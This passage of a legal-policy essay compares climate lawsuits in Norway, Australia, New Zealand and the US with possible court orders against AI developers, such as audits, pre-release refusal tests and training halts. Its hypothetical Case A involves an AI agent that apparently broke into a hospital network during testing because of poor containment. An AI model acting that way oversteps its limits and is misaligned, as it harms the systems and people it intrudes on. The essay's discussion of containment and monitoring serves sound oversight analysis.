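Courts have found it easier to send a decision back to a government than to tell a company what to do. Norway's energy ministry approved the Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil developments in the North Sea after assessing the emissions from producing the oil and gas, but not from burning them. All 11 Norwegian Supreme Court judges thought EU law required the ministry to assess both, according to the court's summary (Høyesterett, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig*, 2026).

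The ministry had tried to correct this by studying the missing emissions later. Six judges found the correction inadequate because it ignored the combined emissions of the other Norwegian fields the government had already approved. The other five thought the ministry had done enough. All eleven judges rejected the campaigners' argument that the ministry had to compare the emissions with the remaining carbon budget.

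The majority's approach would matter a lot if governments licensed AI models. A regulator that examined five models like the one in Case B separately might approve them all without noticing that together they tripled the risk of an attack.

The Norwegian ruling did not stop any production. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Breidablikk and Tyrving were already producing and that Yggdrasil is due to start next year. The oil companies were not parties to the case, so they did not automatically lose their permits. *Energy minister can still develop Norway's oil and gas industry* (Norway's News in English, 2026) confirms that the fields can keep operating, but the ministry must reconsider its approvals.

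On 7 October 2026 the High Court of Australia, by three votes to two, invalidated permission to expand the Mount Pleasant coal mine in New South Wales. State law required the planning commission to consider conditions that would keep greenhouse gas emissions as low as practicable. The commission had not considered any such conditions for emissions from burning the coal. Those make up 98% of the project's 870 million tonnes of emissions, according to Drugmand (2026) in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*.

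A community group had won on broader grounds in the lower appeal court. But according to Bulling (2026), in *High Court rules on climate change (and it's a win!)*, all five High Court judges found that the commission had properly considered the mine's likely environmental impacts. The High Court upheld only the point about conditions. Law360 Australia's *High Court Emission Ruling's Narrow Focus May Blunt Impact* reports that planning lawyers expect this narrow basis to limit the ruling's influence.

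The state parliament soon reduced its effect on this mine too. On 21 November it passed a law that lets the owner produce up to 16.5 million tons a year until 2032 or until it obtains a new approval, according to MiningMX's *New South Wales passes law to allow major coal mine expansion* (2026).

American claimants would struggle to win even this much. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency could approve a railway serving Utah's oilfields without studying the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. An agency that approved a data centre would probably cite that case to avoid studying the models a company might train there.

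### What an order to an AI developer might say

Damages are the natural remedy in Case A because nobody has to supervise the developer once it pays the sum the judge sets. A declaration, such as the finding of breach that Florida wants against OpenAI, also needs no supervision, but it changes little unless the company acts on it. The residents in Case B want the developer to behave differently, so they would need a stronger order.

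**Publish and revise a risk assessment.** The mildest of these orders would follow the Paris model. The developer would have six months to publish an assessment of how people could use its AI model to cause mass casualties and what it will do about each danger. It would also have to revise the assessment before every major release. A judge could check that the assessment covers the required subjects and that the measures match the risks. The residents would do most of the supervising by reading the assessment and returning to court if something was missing.

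The developer would object, fairly, that a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the judge could let it file the sensitive parts confidentially. It would also argue that it already publishes a safety framework and system cards. The order's main weakness is that a developer could comply by copying from those documents, much as TotalEnergies plans to draw on its sustainability report.

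**Admit outside auditors.** To check the assessment, the residents could ask for an auditor whom the judge approves and the developer pays. The order would give the auditor access to the model before release, to incident logs and to safety staff, and require regular reports to the court. The judge could verify that the auditor was independent and had received this access, but would rely on the auditor for technical conclusions.

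American judges have imposed outside supervision on unwilling companies. In 2013, a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books and appointed a monitor to review its compliance with competition law. Apple complained about his fees of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives, but the appeals court refused to remove him.

An AI developer would argue that outside auditors might leak trade secrets or make the model's weights easier to steal. The judge could reduce that risk by requiring the auditors to work on the company's premises. Anthropic's agreement with METR also makes it difficult for a developer to claim that outside access is unworkable.

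But auditors can miss things. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook had to hire outside assessors to check its privacy controls. The accounting firm PwC reported that the controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. Facebook knew during that period that users' data had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

**Meet a stated safeguard before release.** A stricter order would forbid the release until the model passed a particular test. For example, an independent laboratory could send the model 300 requests for help with biological weapons, disguised in the ways that attackers use, and the model would have to refuse them all. If there are no failures in n independent attempts, then with about 95% confidence

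true failure rate < 3/n.

A run of 300 attempts without a failure supports a failure rate below 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the laboratory would need 30,000 such attempts.

A judge can check such a result without understanding how the model works, and the laboratory would do most of the supervising. But the formula is reliable only if the test resembles what real attackers do. Attackers will invent new methods after the release, so the judge would have to let either side ask for a new test as those methods changed. Passing the test would also not prove that the yearly risk of an attack had fallen from 0.14% to 0.12%.

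The developer would argue, as TotalEnergies did, that it should choose its own safeguards. The Paris judges agreed because of the wording of one French statute, which would not bind a judge hearing a negligence or nuisance claim. The developer could also bring evidence from vaccine researchers whose legitimate questions the model would refuse. The residents would have the strongest case if they took the test from the developer's own safety framework, since the company could hardly call its own test unreasonable.

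An order that only told a developer to be safe would be hard to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeal court that covers Florida threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data security programme, because it did not specify what the company had to do. The eight states suing OpenAI should expect the same objection to the order they want on self-improving models.

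A court could forbid a developer to start any training run above 10^26 operations, the figure in California's SB 53, until an auditor approved its containment measures. A run of that size occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months, so a technical monitor with access to the company's computing records would probably notice one. The monitor would find it harder to tell whether several smaller runs were parts of a single large one, or whether the developer had moved the work to an affiliate abroad. The judge would need expert help to supervise the order for as long as it lasted.

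The developer would argue that rivals would continue, that the order would also stop harmless work, and that training alone injures nobody. Case A partly rebuts the last point, because a model can do damage during testing, before any customer uses it. OpenAI's voluntary pause shows that pausing is possible, but a company gives up much more if it needs a judge's permission to resume.

### Why American courts would resist a halt

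A federal judge would usually assess a request for a permanent injunction under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent, and an appeal court held that a patent owner who wins should nearly always get an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a plaintiff must show that:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury
- money and other legal remedies cannot adequately compensate for that injury
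- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction
- an injunction would not harm the public interest

A plaintiff can therefore prove that a company broke the law and still not get a court order to stop it. The residents in Case B would easily show that money is inadequate, because it cannot compensate the dead. But irreparable injury would be as hard to show as it is for a preliminary injunction.

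The other two requirements favour the $8 million safeguard over a halt. The judge would count the developer's lost profits and users' loss of a useful product against a halt, even if the developer had been careless.

The Supreme Court has often preferred a narrower remedy. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the US Navy was dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without the pollution permit it needed. The Court held that the trial judge could let the exercises continue while the Navy applied for one. In *Geertson*, the alfalfa farmers had standing and the government had skipped a required environmental study, but the Court still overturned a nationwide ban on planting because cancelling the government's approval of the crop could have protected the farmers.

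In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save the snail darter, a small endangered fish. Congress had flatly prohibited federal agencies from wiping out an endangered species, so the Court could not weigh the costs and benefits of stopping the dam. No American statute prohibits training a dangerous AI model in such absolute terms. If Congress passed one, claimants would find it much easier to get a court to halt training.

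Most of the AI suits are in state courts applying state law, which do not have to follow *eBay*, though many weigh similar considerations. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dust and vibration from a cement plant were damaging neighbours' land. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, and New York's highest court let it keep running if it paid the neighbours for the permanent damage. That compromise would not help the residents in Case B, who want to prevent an attack and have no damaged land for the developer to pay for.

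A halt before trial is also expensive for the plaintiff. California generally requires a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a pause cost a developer $10 million a day, six months would cost about $1.8 billion. Judges have some freedom over the amount of security, but few nonprofits could provide even a small fraction of $1.8 billion. Florida judges can excuse the state from providing security, so the state's attorney general can ask for a temporary halt without risking that money.

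## How legislatures and constitutions can block such suits

A court can order a remedy only while the claim behind it exists, and a legislature can usually abolish the claim. New Zealand's parliament abolished the claim in a climate case in August 2026, eight months before the trial. In the United States, oil companies are asking the Supreme Court to hold that federal law already rules out a similar case. AI developers could benefit from either kind of protection. They also have free-speech defences, which apply more readily to them than to oil companies because much of what their models produce is text.

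### Smith v Fonterra

Mike Smith, a Māori elder with an interest in coastal land in northern New Zealand, sued seven companies in 2019, including the dairy company Fonterra. Together they were responsible for about a third of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. He asked for a declaration that the companies had acted unlawfully and an injunction requiring their emissions to peak by 2025 and reach net zero by 2050. Alternatively, he asked for an order, which the court could suspend, that they stop all net emissions immediately. He did not ask for money.

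Smith relied on public nuisance, negligence and a proposed new tort of damaging the climate system. A High Court judge struck out the first two claims in 2020, and the Court of Appeal struck out all three in 2021. The appeal judges called climate change "polycentric", meaning that a decision about it affects many people who are not in court.

In *Michael John Smith v Fonterra Co-operative Group Ltd* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Zealand unanimously reinstated all three claims, deciding only that they were arguable. The companies were complying with every regulation, but the judges held that Parliament had not displaced tort law, and noted that the country's main planning statute expressly preserved common-law claims. On causation, they looked to old cases in which several polluters had put sewage into the same river, but wanted to hear evidence before deciding whether to treat greenhouse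 gases the same way.

The High Court scheduled a 15-week trial for April 2027. According to *Smith v Fonterra*, a summary on an Australian environmental law site, three defendants tried to bring an unlimited number of overseas companies into the case. The judge refused, partly because adding them would probably have delayed the trial.

### The Act that ended the case

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Act by 67 votes to 53 on 18 August 2026. Under the Act, nobody is liable in tort for harm that greenhouse gas emissions cause through climate change. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change-related torts* explains that the Act protects the government as well as companies, and that it applies to emissions from a company's customers, to every kind of remedy, and to torts that courts have not yet recognised. It also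 applies to pending cases, without compensation. People can still sue a factory whose ash falls on their buildings, and can still ask judges to review the government's climate decisions.

New Zealand's justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, argued in the National Party's *Government clarifies climate change tort law* (2026) that the case was creating uncertainty for businesses and that the government should manage climate policy nationally. The explanatory note to the government's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* warned of a "parallel and contradictory regime" alongside the existing climate statute.

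Hartwich (2024), in *Absurd*, objected to the New Zealand Supreme Court's ruling because the country's emissions trading scheme limits total emissions. If a court made the defendant companies emit less, others could buy the spare permits and emit more.

Higham, Bradeen and colleagues (2026), in *Submission to the New Zealand Justice Select Committee*, replied that judges in climate cases had consistently left policy choices to governments. They thought Parliament should wait for the courts to establish what the law was before deciding whether to change it. They also found no evidence that abolishing claims attracts investment.

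The government's process also drew criticism. Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* reports that the defendants gave ministers a proposed amendment in 2024. In June 2025 officials recommended against intervening while the case was active, but the government went ahead. Neither the climate statute nor the trading scheme compensates people harmed by climate change, so blocking Smith's suit in Parliament left them with no substitute for a tort claim.

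The government had a good argument against letting a judge plan the emissions of a third of the economy. Its argument against a declaration was weaker, and it had little reason to act before the trial, since Parliament could have overridden any order it disliked. Hartwich's objection is the strongest against Smith's injunction, but it would not help an AI developer, because no country caps the total risk from AI. Making one model safer therefore does not automatically entitle a rival to make another more dangerous.

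Smith's choice of remedies also gave his opponents an argument against his suit. In Verfassungsblog's *New Zealand’s Shameful Climate Tort Law* (2026), Sam Bookman describes how Fonterra publicised a forecast of 10,500 lost jobs, based on an immediate halt that Smith had requested only as an alternative. Bookman thinks a court was unlikely to grant it. The nonprofits suing AI developers in California are much more open to this kind of argument because a ban on new models is central to their case.

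The Act may not last, because Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori all promised to repeal it. The governing coalition lost its majority in the November election, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), but Prime Minister Christopher Luxon can stay in office if the centrist Opportunity Party supports him. Oliver (2026) reports in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* that a new government is unlikely before the new year.

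### When a constitution protects the claim

New Zealand's courts cannot strike down a statute. Smith has challenged the government's decision to legislate, but Bookman thinks a challenge to the Act itself is extremely unlikely to succeed.

Other legislatures have less freedom. In *Kluger v. White* (1973), the Florida Supreme Court held that legislators may not abolish an established right to sue without providing a reasonable alternative, unless they can show an overpowering public necessity. A Florida law that abolished negligence claims against AI developers and offered no alternative would have to pass that test. In Europe, under the right to a fair trial, the European Court of Human Rights requires a state to have compelling reasons of general interest for changing the law to decide a pending case.

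Neither rule protects an American plaintiff from Congress, because federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes.

### Displacement and preemption

In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies for public nuisance. The plaintiffs wanted a federal judge to cap the companies' carbon dioxide emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. They relied on federal common law, a small body of rules that federal judges have developed for matters such as pollution that crosses state borders.

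The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the Clean Air Act had displaced the judge-made rules by giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of deciding whether and how to limit these emissions, even though the agency had not yet set any limits for power stations. The justices added that an expert agency was better equipped for the task than judges issuing injunctions case by case.

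Displacement applies only to federal common law. Congress can displace it merely by legislating on the same question. To preempt, or override, state law, Congress must say so, regulate a field so completely that it leaves no room for the states, or pass a law that conflicts with theirs. The Court in *American Electric Power* left open whether the Clean Air Act preempts state nuisance claims, so climate plaintiffs turned to state law.

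### Suncor v. Boulder

The city and county of Boulder sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in a Colorado court in 2018, seeking money towards the local costs of climate change, such as wildfire and flood costs. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) lists claims for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and conspiracy, based partly on allegations that the companies misled the public about their products.

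In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court let Boulder's case continue by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that federal common law could not block the claims because the Clean Air Act had displaced it. It also held that the Act did not preempt a claim for damages, since Boulder was not asking the court to regulate emissions.

The companies took the case to the US Supreme Court, which agreed to decide whether federal law precludes such claims and whether the Court has jurisdiction to rule before a trial. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, the companies' lawyer argued that the Constitution prevents a state from applying its law to conduct elsewhere, even when the conduct harms people inside the state. According to Drugmand, Justice Kagan asked what constitutional text or precedent supported this. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that people often sue in their own state over harm that began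 in another.

Justice Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and said Boulder faced a "wall of precedents". One is *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), in which Vermont landowners sued over pollution from a New York paper mill. The Court held that the Clean Water Act barred claims under Vermont's law but allowed claims under New York's. Applying the law of the state where the pollution originates is manageable for one mill, but Boulder's claim concerns emissions from all over the world.

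In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the basis for regulating them. This complicated the companies' other argument, because Boulder can now argue that there is little federal regulation for its case to conflict with. Suncor answers that its argument "does not depend on" the agency's view (Bracewell, 2026).

The case was still undecided in early December, and Beveridge & Diamond expect a ruling before July 2027. Justice Alito did not take part, so the remaining eight justices could split evenly.

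| Possible outcome | Boulder's case | State tort claims about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for lack of jurisdiction | Continues in Colorado | Preemption stays unsettled |
| A 4–4 split | Continues, but the Court sets no precedent | Preemption stays unsettled |
| Boulder wins on preemption | Continues | Plaintiffs gain a precedent for suing over a global problem under state law |
| The companies win under the Clean Air Act | Ends, at least in large part | Little direct effect |
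| The companies win under the Constitution | Ends, at least in large part | Developers gain a defence against some out-of-state claims |

AI has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act. Congress has not told any agency to decide how safe a frontier model must be, so a developer could not point to a federal system that state judges were disrupting. A ruling for the oil companies based only on that Act would therefore have little effect on AI claims.

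A broad constitutional ruling would be a greater threat to these suits. OpenAI could argue that Florida may not use its own law to control how a company in California trains a model. Florida would answer that ChatGPT operates in Florida and injures people there, so the case is more like an ordinary suit over a defective car than one over carbon dioxide emissions. The hospital in Case A could make the same argument. The residents in Case B would be safer suing a Californian developer in California under Californian law, because California would then be controlling conduct within its own borders.

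Developers would also have to show that their case differs from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court let California ban the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

### Attempts to preempt state AI law

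Congress could pass a federal law that preempts such suits. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The department has had trouble doing this in climate litigation, where Columbia reports that judges dismissed its suits to stop Hawaii and Michigan from suing oil companies.

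In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state regulation of AI development. It also recommended barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress applied that rule to tort claims, the families in Case B could not recover from the developer after an attack, even if the developer had carelessly left out a safeguard. The rule would not affect the hospital's claim in Case A, because no outsider misused the agent.

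The November 2026 midterm elections left neither party with the 60 Senate seats needed to pass most bills under the current rules, so a preemption law will probably require votes from both parties. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass before the new one meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The wording of any new law would matter greatly, because Congress can abolish tort claims without mentioning them. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing their own "requirements" on certain medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that these "requirements" include duties under tort law, so a patient injured when a catheter burst could not sue its maker for negligence. The following year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a claim over a drug's warning label because Congress had enacted no such bar for prescription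 drugs.

The patient in *Riegel* was at least protected by a regulator's approval of the catheter before sale. A federal AI law that barred state requirements without setting up a similar check would leave the public with neither prior review nor the ability to sue under state law.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects internet companies from liability as publishers of information that others provide. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a social network, the victim generally has to sue the user.

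Section 230 is a poor fit for a chatbot's answer because the company's own model writes the answer, and the statute denies protection to anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. A developer has a better argument for protection when its product reproduces a passage from another website. Courts have not settled how to separate the two situations, but Section 230 should give no protection in Case A, where the harm came from breaking into a network, not from publishing anything.

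The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a more serious obstacle. The *Garcia* judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech, but she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider either point.

Developers can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and worried that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. But a developer does much more to produce a chatbot's answer than a publisher does to produce an author's book.

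Plaintiffs can cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and no AI developer is likely to concede that.

In Case B, the developer would argue that ordering it to make its model refuse questions about pathogens is censorship. This argument is strongest if the order also blocks material found in ordinary textbooks. An order that covers only detailed help with a weapon would be easier to defend, because preventing mass murder is about as strong a reason for restricting speech as a government can have. An order to test a model or contain an agent restricts speech much less, if at all.

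### National security

Developers may also argue that a state court should not slow a technology on which the country's defence depends. Judges have occasionally blocked state laws that interfered with foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the president's agreements with other governments. Suncor and ExxonMobil have tried a version of this argument, but Transnational Litigation Blog calls the doctrine "mostly moribund". An AI developer would have a better case if the president made an agreement with China on frontier models and a state court's order interfered with it.

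A narrower defence protects military contractors. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a company is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This could protect a developer that built a model to the Pentagon's specifications, but it should not protect one that sells a commercial model merely because the Pentagon also buys it.

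### The directive the EU withdrew

European legislators have declined to help people who sue over harm from AI, but have not blocked their suits. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's proven carelessness had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

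The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The presumption would therefore have done little for the families in Case B, whose main difficulty is proving that the attacker used the model. In Case A, it could have helped a European hospital link poor containment to the agent's behaviour, but the logs already provide most of the evidence for that link.

### Who should decide

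There are good reasons to leave a general halt on training frontier models to Congress. Legislators can hear from everyone a decision affects, pay for research and revise a rule when the technology changes, while a judge hears mainly from the two sides in a case. A court-ordered halt would affect hospitals, software companies and national defence, and voters could not remove a federal judge who got it wrong.

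These are weaker reasons to reject a claim for damages or a particular safeguard. Higham and colleagues point out that judges routinely apply tort law to activities that legislators also regulate. In 2024, for example, the UK Supreme Court let a canal owner sue a water company over sewage despite a detailed statutory scheme. When legislators have set no safety standard, a court that dismisses the claim leaves the decision to the developer rather than to legislators.

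The Senate's 99–1 vote against suspending state AI laws also undermines the claim that state judges are defying Congress when they hear AI cases. The vote is only modest evidence of what senators wanted, because it was not specifically about tort law, but it is hard to read as a wish for fewer state rules.

Judges still have reason to be cautious about filling the gap in legislation. Legislators may have left it because they considered a rule and could not agree on one, and a company should not have to guess which of several failed bills a court will impose. A judge can avoid imposing any of them by applying ordinary negligence principles, for example by asking whether the developer ignored its own test results.

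### Shield laws and safety laws

A victory in court can prompt either a law that protects the industry or one that regulates it. After American cities sued gun companies, Congress passed a statute in 2005 that barred most such claims and required courts to dismiss pending ones. Oil companies want similar protection. The Stop the Climate Shakedowns Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would end pending climate suits, but it has not left committee. Bavaria has proposed that Germany bar private climate claims over emissions that the authorities had permitted. Copying that proposal for AI would be difficult because governments do not issue permits for frontier models.

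In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's constitutional court held that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the years after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to a 65% cut. After *KlimaSeniorinnen*, by contrast, Switzerland's parliament declared that the country had already done enough.

AI litigation has already contributed to regulation. After Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, she campaigned for a California law on companion chatbots. The governor signed it in October 2025, before her case had gone to trial. The law requires operators to have procedures for dealing with users who talk about suicide, and lets injured people sue.

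These examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that legislatures respond more to the size of the threat to an industry than to whether a plaintiff has won. New Zealand acted before Smith had proved anything. An order to halt would give AI developers a much stronger case for immunity in Congress than an order for an $8 million safeguard. Developers also have the money to fund a campaign for immunity. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour national rules over state ones. But the industry is divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that wants stronger safeguards.

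Congress could also protect developers from lawsuits while compensating injured people through a fund. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market. A 1986 law limited suits against the remaining ones and created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of carelessness. A similar fund could pay the hospital in Case A sooner than a lawsuit would. It would not help the residents in Case B unless Congress also gave a regulator the power to require safeguards before release.
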